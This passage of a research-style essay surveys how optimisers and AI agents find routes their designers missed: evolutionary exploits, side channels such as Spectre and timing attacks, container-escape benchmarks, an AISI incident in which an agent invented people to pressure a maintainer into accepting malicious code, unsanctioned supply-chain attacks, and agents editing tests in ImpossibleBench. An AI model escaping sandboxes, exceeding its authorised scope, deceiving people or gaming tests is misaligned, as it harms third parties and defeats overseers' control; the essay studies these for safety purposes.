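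In Qbert, the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. One of the evolved networks completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game did not move on to the next level. The best previous score by a program was about 24,000. The researchers could watch this happen but couldn't explain it. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game's original developers didn't know about the bug either, although they had made a different version of Qbert.

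The network could not use the bug reliably. It got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions, and neither of the other two long training runs reached comparably high scores. This suggests that the search found by chance a sequence of moves that sometimes triggered the bug.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (OpenAI, 2019) describes hide-and-seek agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program gradually changes its behaviour to earn more reward.

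In a simulated space with boxes and ramps that both teams could move and lock in place, one team hid and the other tried to see them. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then locked the ramps out of reach, and the researchers expected the contest to end there.

In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers found that they could climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too. The hiders eventually responded by locking the boxes as well. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that the agents developed six strategies, "some of which we did not know our environment supported". In other cases, hiders took a box and ran out of the play area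 with it, or agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

Box surfing was possible because the designers had deliberately let agents grip boxes and push themselves along, but had not considered that an agent might do both while standing on a box. It didn't require a programming error in the ordinary sense. The office manager made a similar mistake by approving file moves without considering where one of the folders led.

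### Checkers that accepted the wrong answer

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving new versions and counting how many tests each one passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

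In another experiment, the checker compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. The researchers looked at the programs and found that they were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and without those files the checker gave every program full marks.

Language models have since replaced random changes in some of these searches. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model rewrites the better programs and an automatic checker scores the results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. It matched the best known answers to most of them and improved on several. It also exploited loopholes in how they had set up a problem, which they call a "cheating phenomenon".

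Some loopholes arose because a condition had to hold everywhere but the checker tested it only at certain points. Suppose a function must always be positive, and the checker tests only whole numbers. The function (x − 0.5)² − 0.2 passes, since it equals 0.05 at 0 and 1 and is larger at every other whole number, but it equals −0.2 at 0.5. If functions that dip below zero score better, the search will tend to produce functions that do so between the test points. Other loopholes arose because cheap language models gave unreliable answers.

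The language model may not have intended to cheat. If it wrote a program that accidentally benefited from a gap in the checker, the high score would still make that program a parent of later ones. A model that knows how people usually write checkers could also aim for the gap, which random changes cannot do. Georgiev and colleagues' description fits both possibilities. Tests of language-model agents offer better evidence about deliberate rule-breaking.

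Mathematicians can sometimes close such gaps with a proof. For one construction in the Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction, Georgiev and colleagues used another AI system to write a proof and a third to translate it into a form a computer could verify. This worked only because the proof was simple enough. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a more recent paper on AlphaEvolve, leaves it to the mathematician to design checkers whose scores reflect the intended mathematics. Once the checker is correct, the search can try almost any code, so a mistake in the checker could undermine everything that follows.

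### Whether specialists knew, and whether the rules allowed it

| Case | Did specialists already know the route? | Did it use a permitted action? |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | They knew the weakness. Textbooks cover the errors of the Euler method. | Yes. The creatures could move their joints as fast as they liked. |
| Tic-tac-toe player | Programmers knew that oversized data could exhaust a computer's memory. | Probably. Lehman and colleagues call the moves nonexistent, but the board was infinite. |
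| Thompson's circuit | Engineers knew about electromagnetic coupling, but probably not how to build with it. | Yes. Thompson allowed any arrangement of the cells. |
| Evolved radio | They knew that a length of conductor can act as an antenna, but not that this circuit would use one. | Yes. The experimenters had not assigned the components fixed jobs. |
| Qbert bug | Apparently not, even after decades of play. | Yes. The network only made ordinary joystick moves. |
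| Box surfing | The designers did not, and nobody else had much chance to. | Yes. Agents could grip boxes and push themselves along. |
| Deleted answer files | Yes. Any programmer knows that a program can delete files. | Yes, as far as the rules in force went. |
| AlphaEvolve's loopholes | Yes. Mathematicians know that testing some points doesn't settle the rest. | The checker allowed it, but the mathematical problem did not. |

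Qbert is the clearest case of a program using a flaw that nobody had known about. In most of the other cases, a specialist who had looked in the right place could have warned the designers.

Almost every route used permitted actions, partly because these researchers were not trying to contain anything. They wrote few prohibitions and built few barriers, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a search could get through a barrier built to stop it. The cases are better evidence about what happens when an overseer assumes that a permitted action is harmless.

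### How common these cases are, and how easily people fixed them

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened, so the 90 submissions could represent one experiment in ten or one in 10,000. Lehman and colleagues think such surprises are common, and suggest surveying researchers to measure how common.

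Published papers may well undercount these cases, because researchers tend to fix the problem and report only the final, successful experiment. People also retell the best stories, and details can change in the retelling. For example, in another of the strategies evolved for Qbert, the player repeatedly jumped off the edge to lure an enemy into following. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points to win it back. In the later collection, which lists Chrabaszcz among its contributors, a known bug keeps the game from counting the lost life. The two accounts therefore differ on whether the player exploited a flaw or used the game's rules as written.

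One reliable case is enough to show that an agent doesn't need general intelligence to use options its designer didn't anticipate. Thompson's search ran on an ordinary desktop computer connected to a chip, and contained no knowledge of electromagnetism. Georgiev and colleagues compared a weaker, cheaper language model with a stronger, more expensive one, and found that the weaker model needed about twice as many attempts on one problem. But they measured progress on the mathematics, not how many loopholes each model exploited.

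Many of the flaws were easy to notice, and most were easy to fix once noticed. In 1997, for example, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a ship, and got nearly perfect results so quickly that he became suspicious. The software was applying a force too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

Some fixes led to new exploits, as the manager's bans did with the complaints agent. Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jumped by scoring the height of their centre of gravity, but some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground, and got creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

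Charles Ofria needed several attempts to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it. When he made the test resemble their normal surroundings, they evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. He succeeded by tracking how fast each family line copied itself in the main population.

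William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

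## Side channels and unintended programs in computer security

Computer security offers better evidence about barriers than experiments in which nobody was trying to contain the program. For more than fifty years, engineers have built systems to protect secrets while other specialists have looked for ways to extract them. Designers often write threat models, so we can compare their assumptions with the routes people later found.

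Human experts found nearly all of these routes, although machines are now used to search for them too. The record is therefore better evidence of how careful defenders' models of their systems go wrong than of what an AI agent could find.

### Lampson's program that must not leak

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and doesn't want the data to reach the program's owner. The customer can notice wrong answers and complain, but will usually see no sign of a leak. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*.

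The program could leak the customer's data by saving it in a file that the program's owner can read. If the customer forbids permanent files, the program could use a temporary one, which it may well need for legitimate work, and the owner could read it before it is deleted. The program could also encode data in the bill for its services. On a computer that stops two programs from using the same file at once, it could open and close a file in a pattern, which the owner's program could detect by trying to open the same file. It could also alternate between heavy computation and idling, so that another program can detect the computer slowing down.

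| Class of channel | Lampson's example | His remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the program can write and its owner can read | The operating system identifies every kind of storage and prevents its misuse |
| Legitimate | The bill | The customer determines what the bill says, as with a purchase order |
| Covert | The program's effect on the computer's speed | The operating system makes the program's activity follow a pattern set by the customer |

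A *covert channel* sends information through something that nobody meant for communication. The sender leaks on purpose, whereas in a side channel the victim leaks by accident. The same physical effect can often serve as either.

Lampson pointed out that a covert channel can work however faint the effect is. Suppose the computer's speed gives the receiver the right bit only 51 per cent of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Information theory puts the capacity of this channel at

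1 + 0.51 log₂ 0.51 + 0.49 log₂ 0.49 ≈ 0.00029 bits per signal

so a good code needs about 3,500 signals for each bit. At a thousand signals a second, a 128-bit secret key would still get out in under eight minutes.

Forbidding the program from calling any other program would stop all these leaks, but Lampson thought this quite impractical, since the program would also have to do without the operating system. The operating system must therefore block every channel, so its designers have to list them all. Lampson believed the number of channels was finite, but he doubted there was any rigorous way to identify every channel "in any system of even moderate complexity". His examples covered the possibilities he had been able to think of, and he credited the two subtlest, the file-opening pattern and the changes in speed, to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

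According to course slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert channel would make the system unreasonably slow. One idea was to show each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, since users could also judge time from outside the system.

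Covert channels are also hard to find by looking for faults. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that they are typically side effects of trusted software that is working properly.

### What a stopwatch adds to a password check

Suppose a password consists of eight lower-case letters, so there are 26^8, or about 209 billion, possibilities. A program compares each guess with the password from left to right, stops at the first wrong letter to save time, and answers only "right" or "wrong". At one guess per second, someone who sees only the answers could need more than 6,600 years to find the password.

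With an accurate enough stopwatch, the same person needs less than four minutes. If the first letter of a guess is right, the program also compares the second, so it takes slightly longer to answer. The person can therefore find the letters one at a time, with at most 26 guesses for each letter and 8 × 26 = 208 guesses in total.

The designer expected this program to have two outputs, but its running time was a third. The programmer can fix this by comparing all eight letters every time. A rule that locks the account after three wrong guesses would also work, and someone could write that rule without knowing about timing attacks.

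### Kocher's attack on secret keys

Kocher (1995) reported in *Announce*, a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, that an attacker could find secret keys by measuring how long a system took to process messages. The full paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, followed in 1996. In it, Kocher acknowledged that people already knew timing could leak information, but showed that it could reveal the whole key. Intuition might suggest that timing would reveal only a little about a key, such as how many of its bits were ones.

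The vulnerable systems worked through the key bit by bit and did an extra multiplication whenever they reached a 1. Some multiplications take slightly longer than others, depending on the numbers. An eavesdropper who knows the messages and the system's design can calculate which messages should be slow if the next bit is a 1, then check whether they were. As with the password, the eavesdropper can solve the key piece by piece, so a 256-bit key takes only 512 tests, two for each bit, even though it has 2^256 possible values.

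On a 120-MHz computer, one complete calculation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a millisecond. Kocher found that an eavesdropper with 250 measurements could still tell a right guess about the next piece of the key from a wrong one in about 88 per cent of trials. The eavesdropper could also recover from mistakes, because later predictions stop matching the measurements after a wrong guess.

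Designers could try to make every calculation take the same time, but Kocher explained why this was hard. Compilers rearrange code, and recently used data arrives faster than other data. Random delays help less than one might expect, because the number of measurements needed grows only with the square of the noise. If 1,000 measurements are enough when the standard deviation is 10 milliseconds, raising it to a full second makes the attack require

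1,000 × (1,000 / 10)² = 10 million measurements.

Kocher thought that most attackers couldn't collect that many, but cryptographers usually want a much larger safety margin.

Kocher recommended *blinding*, in which the system multiplies each message by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. The eavesdropper no longer knows which numbers the system is multiplying, so they can't predict which calculations will be slow. Blinding adds little computation, and the designer doesn't need a list of everything that affects timing. Kocher cautioned that it does not provably prevent timing attacks.

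### Spectre and the guesses that processors take back

A processor often has to wait for data from memory before it knows which instructions come next. Instead of sitting idle, it guesses and runs ahead, which is called *speculative execution*. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the work and restores its earlier working values. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues write in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) that people had assumed wrong guesses had no security implications because the processor reverses them.

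But the processor doesn't reverse everything. It keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a *cache*, and any data it loaded there because of a wrong guess stays there.

Suppose a pharmacist saves time by fetching medicines before checking who is asking. A stranger asks for the medicine named in a neighbour's sealed prescription. The pharmacist opens the prescription, fetches the medicine, then checks the stranger's identity and refuses. The pharmacist reseals the prescription but leaves the medicine behind the counter. The stranger then asks for common medicines one at a time and can tell which is the neighbour's because it arrives at once.

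In a Spectre attack, the intruder gets the processor to predict that a safety check will succeed. The processor reads the secret, then cancels the work when the check fails. The intruder then times ordinary memory reads to find out what the cancelled work left in the cache. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated this on processors from Intel, AMD, Samsung and Qualcomm. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read the memory of the browser meant to confine it.

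Processor designers knew that a wrong guess by the processor could change the cache, and cryptographers had been using cache timing in attacks for more than a decade, but the designers' model did not account for the two together. The intruder's instructions were all permitted, since a web page may run code and measure time. The processor made the forbidden read while acting on a wrong guess, and its official description leaves out that work.

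Meltdown, an attack closely related to Spectre, read the operating system's memory by exploiting a flaw in how Intel processors cancelled out-of-order work. Kocher and colleagues note that the patch widely applied against Meltdown did not protect against Spectre.

### Why software could not close the gap

*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's attempt to protect its Chrome browser. It distinguishes the computer state that programmers see, such as the numbers in memory, from the processor's hidden state, such as which of those numbers are also in the cache. A processor is correct if the visible results are always right. Many hidden states correspond to the same visible state, and a program can distinguish them only by differences in speed.

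A program can therefore store information in the hidden state and read it back by timing operations, even on a processor that meets its specification. To prevent this, designers would have to give up the caching and speculative execution that make processors fast, or stop programs from measuring time.

Google tried making clocks less precise, but programs can build their own clock from shared memory, or repeat a tiny delay until a coarse clock can measure the total. Google also tried changing the code that Chrome runs, and measured how much this slowed a standard JavaScript test.

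| Change to the code | Slowdown | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Make the processor wait at every branch | 2.8 times | Wrong guesses about where a jump leads, and reads of outdated values |
| Avoid the usual predictor for indirect jumps | 1.52 times | Other kinds of guess, and processors on which the method doesn't work |
| Force every array position into its legal range | 10 per cent | Safety checks on anything other than array positions |
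| Extend the same idea to other safety checks | 19 per cent | Jumps to places the program would never go, and reads of outdated values |

The protective instructions don't change a program's visible results, so they look like wasted work. An engineer trying to speed up Chrome's JavaScript engine removed some of them by accident.

The hardest problem was that a processor may briefly use an outdated value because it predicts that a read doesn't depend on an earlier, unfinished write. This might happen with any read in the browser. Mcilroy and colleagues write that this variant "defeats everything we could think of", and they knew of no way to stop it in software.

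Google then stopped trying to keep secrets from code running in the same process (a running program with its own area of memory). Chrome now puts different websites in different processes, so even if a page can read everything in its own process, other sites' data should not be there. Engineers can use this defence without knowing every variant of Spectre, but they must trust the hardware to keep processes apart. Kocher and colleagues had already read another process's memory in the native-code version of their attack.

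### Weird machines

Besides timing a program, intruders can push it into a state its author never planned for and then use it as a new kind of computer. Dartmouth College's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the phrase "weird machine" to a talk about this technique. Dullien's 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* formally defined the idea.

According to Dullien, a programmer starts with an *intended machine*, which moves between certain states in response to inputs. A lift, for example, may be waiting at a floor with its doors open or moving with its doors closed. The programmer then writes a program that makes an ordinary computer imitate the intended machine. Some patterns in the computer's memory represent intended states, and others occur briefly during transitions between them. Dullien calls the rest *weird states*.

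A program that enters a weird state may keep running. Its instructions copy, add and compare whatever numbers are stored, so they may turn one weird state into another. Because an outsider's inputs affect which instructions run, the outsider is now programming a machine that nobody meant to build. An exploit is a program for this machine that breaks one of the original security rules.

Dullien's example is a small program that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password. Anyone who supplies the right password gets the secret, and the program then deletes the pair. He wrote two versions. One keeps the pairs in a simple row. The other is faster and keeps them in a *linked list*, where each record also contains the position of the next. Both do the same job as long as nothing goes wrong.

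He then let an imaginary attacker change one bit of stored data at any moment. In the linked version, this is enough to steal a secret. The attacker uses it to alter a stored position, so that the program starts reading in the middle of a record and treats a secret as a password. After some ordinary requests, the program has replaced the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The program carries out its own instructions in a permitted order throughout, so an overseer who checked only for that would see nothing wrong.

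In the simple version, the attacker gains almost nothing. Nearly any number is a possible password or secret, so flipping a bit usually produces another intended state. Dullien lists the five kinds of change that flipping a single bit can cause and proves that an attacker who can't flip bits could do as well with at most 10,000 extra requests. There are about 4.3 billion possible passwords, so 10,000 extra guesses have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of finding the right one. The proof assumes that the program was secure before anyone flipped a bit.

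The linked version is so much weaker because the number giving the next record's position can take about 4.3 billion values, and only about 5,000 of them point to the start of a record. The programmer had a meaning in mind only for those, roughly one value in 860,000.

A program's specification, if there is one, describes the intended states, and nobody writes down the others. The unintended, or "weird", states an intruder can reach depend on how the programmer arranged the data, on the flaw that let the intruder in and on what the program was doing at the time. The code determines what happens next, as the rules of chess determine the result of perfect play, but in both cases nobody has worked out the answer.

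Experts often underestimate what attackers can do with these machines. Dullien recalls flaws in Sendmail and Apache, two widely used server programs, and random bit changes caused by faulty hardware. Many specialists were convinced that attackers could not exploit each of these flaws, until someone did. He compares a defence that blocks one style of attack to banning one idiom in a programming language, because a programmer can usually express the same thing another way. He prefers defences that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program immediately.

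### Machines that search for side channels

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAT*, turned the search for cache-timing attacks into a guessing game for a reinforcement learner. In each round, a victim program had a secret memory address. The learner could read its own memory and see whether the data came quickly, let the victim run, or guess the address. It gained points for a right guess and lost points for a wrong one, with a small penalty for each step. Each round started with a complete reset, according to *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025), a later attempt to speed up the search.

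Without a description of the cache's design, the learner rediscovered known attacks and found more efficient ones. One new attack, which Luo and colleagues named StealthyStreamline, avoided detectors that count how often data is missing from the cache. On real processors, it leaked information up to 71 per cent faster than the best earlier attacks of its type. The learner also got past several published defences, including detectors that used machine learning. *MACTA*, a related project, trains attackers and detectors against each other because detectors that rely on expert knowledge may not adapt to new attacks.

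People chose the learner's possible actions, specified what it should look for, and worked out which of its attacks were new. It could combine memory reads in ways nobody had tried, but it couldn't have discovered that a processor's power consumption leaks information, because none of its actions measured power.

In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SCAgent, a system that looks for side channels on iPhones. Its language model reads technical documentation and suggests measurements that might reveal what the phone's user is doing. Because language models sometimes invent things, the system then checks that each suggestion fits the documentation, that an ordinary app could make the measurement, and that the result distinguishes one activity from another. The model gets a summary of the rejected suggestions and tries again.

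SCAgent found 39 previously unreported measurements that a spying app could take through 24 of the phone's system interfaces without asking the user for special permission. By combining measurements, the app could tell which of 100 apps was open with 98.1 per cent accuracy and which of 100 websites the user was visiting with 96.7 per cent accuracy.

Xu and colleagues then excluded every channel that earlier iPhone studies had reported, as if Apple had blocked them all. Accuracy fell only to 95.0 per cent for apps and 90.1 per cent for websites, compared with 1 per cent for random guessing. Blocking every published channel would therefore have given users very little protection against this system.

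In response to earlier attacks, Apple had already made some of the phone's statistics less precise and updated them less often. Xu and colleagues reported their findings to the company in January 2026. A smaller test on iOS 26.4.2 identified websites with 96.5 per cent accuracy and apps with 82.0 per cent, so the leak also affected newer software.

SCAgent began with a database of known channels and searched for similar ones. Its 39 measurements were new to specialists, but specialists already knew that system statistics could reveal what a user was doing. AutoCAT's new attack also belonged to a known class. Both systems are good evidence that machines can find unlisted routes of a kind people have already described, but much weaker evidence that a machine could come up with something like Spectre when nobody has suggested where to look.

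Other researchers are building agents for related tasks. *uGen* (2026) presents a system that writes demonstration attacks on processors, and *ProcReverser* (2026) uses several agents to work out how a processor behaves without access to its design.

### Slow discoveries and slow leaks

These side channels were hard to find. Luo and colleagues date the first reported cache-timing attack to 2005, long after caches had become common. Further types followed in 2006, 2014, 2016, 2020, 2021 and 2022. McIlroy and colleagues say that leading experts overlooked the weaknesses behind Spectre for decades. An agent in a sandbox would have much less time, but it might run experiments far faster than those experts. Luo and colleagues cite a case in which people needed up to 100 hours to work out one part of a cache's behaviour by hand. Luo and colleagues' own learner could attack real processors without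 being told that part.

Many of the leaks are also slow, which protects large secrets much better than small ones. Mcilroy and colleagues got more than 1,000 bytes per second from one Spectre attack written in C++, and more than 10 bytes per second from JavaScript with a coarse clock. At 10 bytes per second, leaking a gigabyte would take over three years, but leaking a 32-byte secret key would take about three seconds once the attacker knew where to look.

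Spectre by itself lets an intruder read data, but not change a file or send a message. An intruder who reads a password may then be able to do both. A covert channel is useful only if somebody outside is receiving. These limits would help an overseer who wanted to stop an agent from acting on the world, but they would help less if the overseer wanted to keep a password from it.

Defenders do develop countermeasures to known classes of attack. Blinding, for example, made Kocher's original attack impractical without anyone having to predict the later attacks on caches. But those attacks exploited parts of the computer that blinding was never meant to protect. A defender who had fixed every published weakness in 2017 would still have had processors vulnerable to Spectre, which had not yet been made public.

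## Tests of whether AI agents find routes around restrictions

People found nearly all the recorded routes around security restrictions, and some took decades to find. Researchers can measure how often an AI agent finds such a route by restricting the agent and counting how many times it gets around the restriction.

These tests can measure an agent's ability to get around a restriction or its inclination to do so unasked. To measure ability, researchers tell the agent to get out of its sandbox, and to measure inclination, they give it some other task and watch whether it tries to get out while doing it. Both matter because an agent that could leave but never tries is safe only while its inclination stays the same, and an agent that tries and fails is safe only until it improves.

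### Eighteen ways out of a container

Many developers run AI agents in *containers*, lightweight sandboxes that share the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, with the computer they run on. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), introduced SandboxEscapeBench, 18 scenarios that test whether an agent can break out of a container. Each scenario has a deliberate weakness: four are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the software and settings for running a single container, and six are in the kernel.

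An agent that escaped its container during an ordinary test could gain access to the researchers' own computers. To prevent this, the team ran each container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent had to read a short secret text stored in the virtual machine but outside the container. If it succeeded, it had escaped the container but was still inside the virtual machine.

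The instructions told the agent that it was in a container, that its goal was to escape and that it could do anything necessary, but not which weakness to look for. Each model tried each scenario five times, with up to 2.5 million *tokens* (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per attempt.

An expert rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to escape. The large models did well on the six easiest, which would take a professional under half an hour. These mostly involve mistakes that developers make in practice, such as giving a container far more privileges than it needs. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40 per cent of attempts. No model escaped at levels 4 and 5, where most scenarios would take a professional one to two hours. AISI's summary of these early results, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, reports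 that every successful escape used a weakness that was already public.

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an agent, or a person directing one, could afford to try many times.

The team also told two of the models which weakness to use. With small budgets, the hint helped both a great deal, which suggests that much of their early effort had gone into finding the weakness. With larger budgets, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5.

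Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues had to update their results, because newer models did so much better.

| Model | Successful attempts | Token budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 2.5 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 2.5 million |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 2.5 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% (56% in the update) | 2.5 million |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 2.5 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 100 million |
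| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 100 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% | 100 million |

The last three percentages are calculated from each model's number of failures in 90 attempts. Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once, including the five that no earlier model had solved. In each of its 14 failures, it had crashed its own sandbox while trying to get out. The newer models had 40 times the budget, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

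Some of the low scores reflect a model's willingness as much as its ability. GPT-5.2 did far worse than the older GPT-5, and in 92 per cent of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out. In nearly half of its attempts it also produced something like a refusal, often asking for proof that the work was authorised. Opus 4.5, by contrast, continued until it ran out of tokens. GPT-5.2's score of 27 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what it could do if it persisted, and an overseer who relied on it might choose too weak a sandbox.

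### Routes that nobody planted

Marchand and colleagues built their benchmark from 18 published weaknesses because a fixed set allows a fair comparison between models. They left out hardware side channels, faults in the application a container is running, escapes from the virtual machine, and attempts to persuade the people in charge. They also cite a survey that counts more than 200 weaknesses in container systems. An overseer who repaired all 18 planted weaknesses would still not know whether the container resists attacks outside the benchmark.

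During development, agents reached the secret by four routes that the researchers hadn't planned. Two used the virtual machine software's default login details, which are public. The other two used a known flaw in an outdated kernel that the researchers had chosen for a different flaw. The researchers closed all four routes, but they had overlooked them despite specialising in container escapes and trying to leave exactly one way out of each container.

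The researchers found the extra routes by reading the records of successful escapes. This method can't reveal routes that an agent noticed but didn't use, or routes that no agent tried.

AISI has since tested agents on a network with no planted route. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a company's computer network. A security firm helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the work. The agent had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

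In December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The agents formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

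Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats to the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, and nobody was defending the network while the agents worked. AISI had also misconfigured the router, which let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The agents still had no login details, but we don't know whether they would have succeeded from the intended starting point. The misconfiguration is also a good example of an option the overseers never listed, since the people who built and reviewed the network were wrong about what an agent could do on it.

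In another test, a model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user of a shared computing system could access other users' work and data. AISI puts the cost of finding it at under £150, and says its engineers could follow the route once they saw it but would have been unlikely to find it in a routine review.

Real systems are still often too hard for agents to exploit. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware without planting flaws in them. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some of them in widely used software, but failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the hardest category.

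### When nobody asks for an escape

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI gave them access to the real internet so they could download tools, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

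AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not need to break out of its sandbox, and they never tried to. AISI writes that it did not anticipate agents using this access against real people.

It isn't clear that the agents broke a rule. The instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. But OpenAI notes in its account of the runs that nobody had explained what the agents could and couldn't do on the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it look impossible to complete the task without going outside its scope. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

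It is also unclear what the agent thought it was doing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that the website it was using was probably real. But it still seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model, since most of the actions were part of a single line of activity. One agent also left messages and working accounts online, which later agents found and used.

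AISI then studied this behaviour in a simulation, where it could repeat the conditions without involving real people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned *supply-chain attack* in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked others.

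To complete an attack, an agent must both attempt it and succeed, so a more able model would complete more attacks even if it made the same number of attempts. The increase from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent therefore doesn't show that the newer model was nearly five times as willing. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned activity more often than the older models, but it also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had worked out that the reply was probably automatic.

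OpenAI's own tests give a different impression. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes the newer model as much less likely to get round controls in ordinary office and browsing work. Both sets of results could be right, because how likely an agent is to get round controls depends on its task, its instructions and how hard the legitimate route is. A low rate in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

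AISI found that every frontier model it had tested tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly searched the internet for answers or attacked systems that weren't part of the test, while Claude models tended to bypass their sandbox restrictions.

### Tasks that an honest agent must fail

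Cheating is hard to measure when an agent could also have succeeded honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this difficulty in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks in which an agent's code must pass a set of tests, then changed the tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. They told the agents to follow the description, so any agent that passed had cheated.

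GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of a set of realistic software tasks that had been made impossible by giving a single test the wrong answer. On short, self-contained problems altered in the same way, it passed 2.9 per cent. These tests come closer than the escape tests to measuring an agent's inclination to get around restrictions, because any competent programming agent can edit a test file.

Some agents edited the tests even though their instructions forbade it. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or that changed when two values counted as equal. The complaints agent behaved the same way when its manager forbade one sham closure at a time. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated much less, because it had mostly been editing them, but agents could still use the other methods.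 Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made the agents worse at the original, honest tasks.

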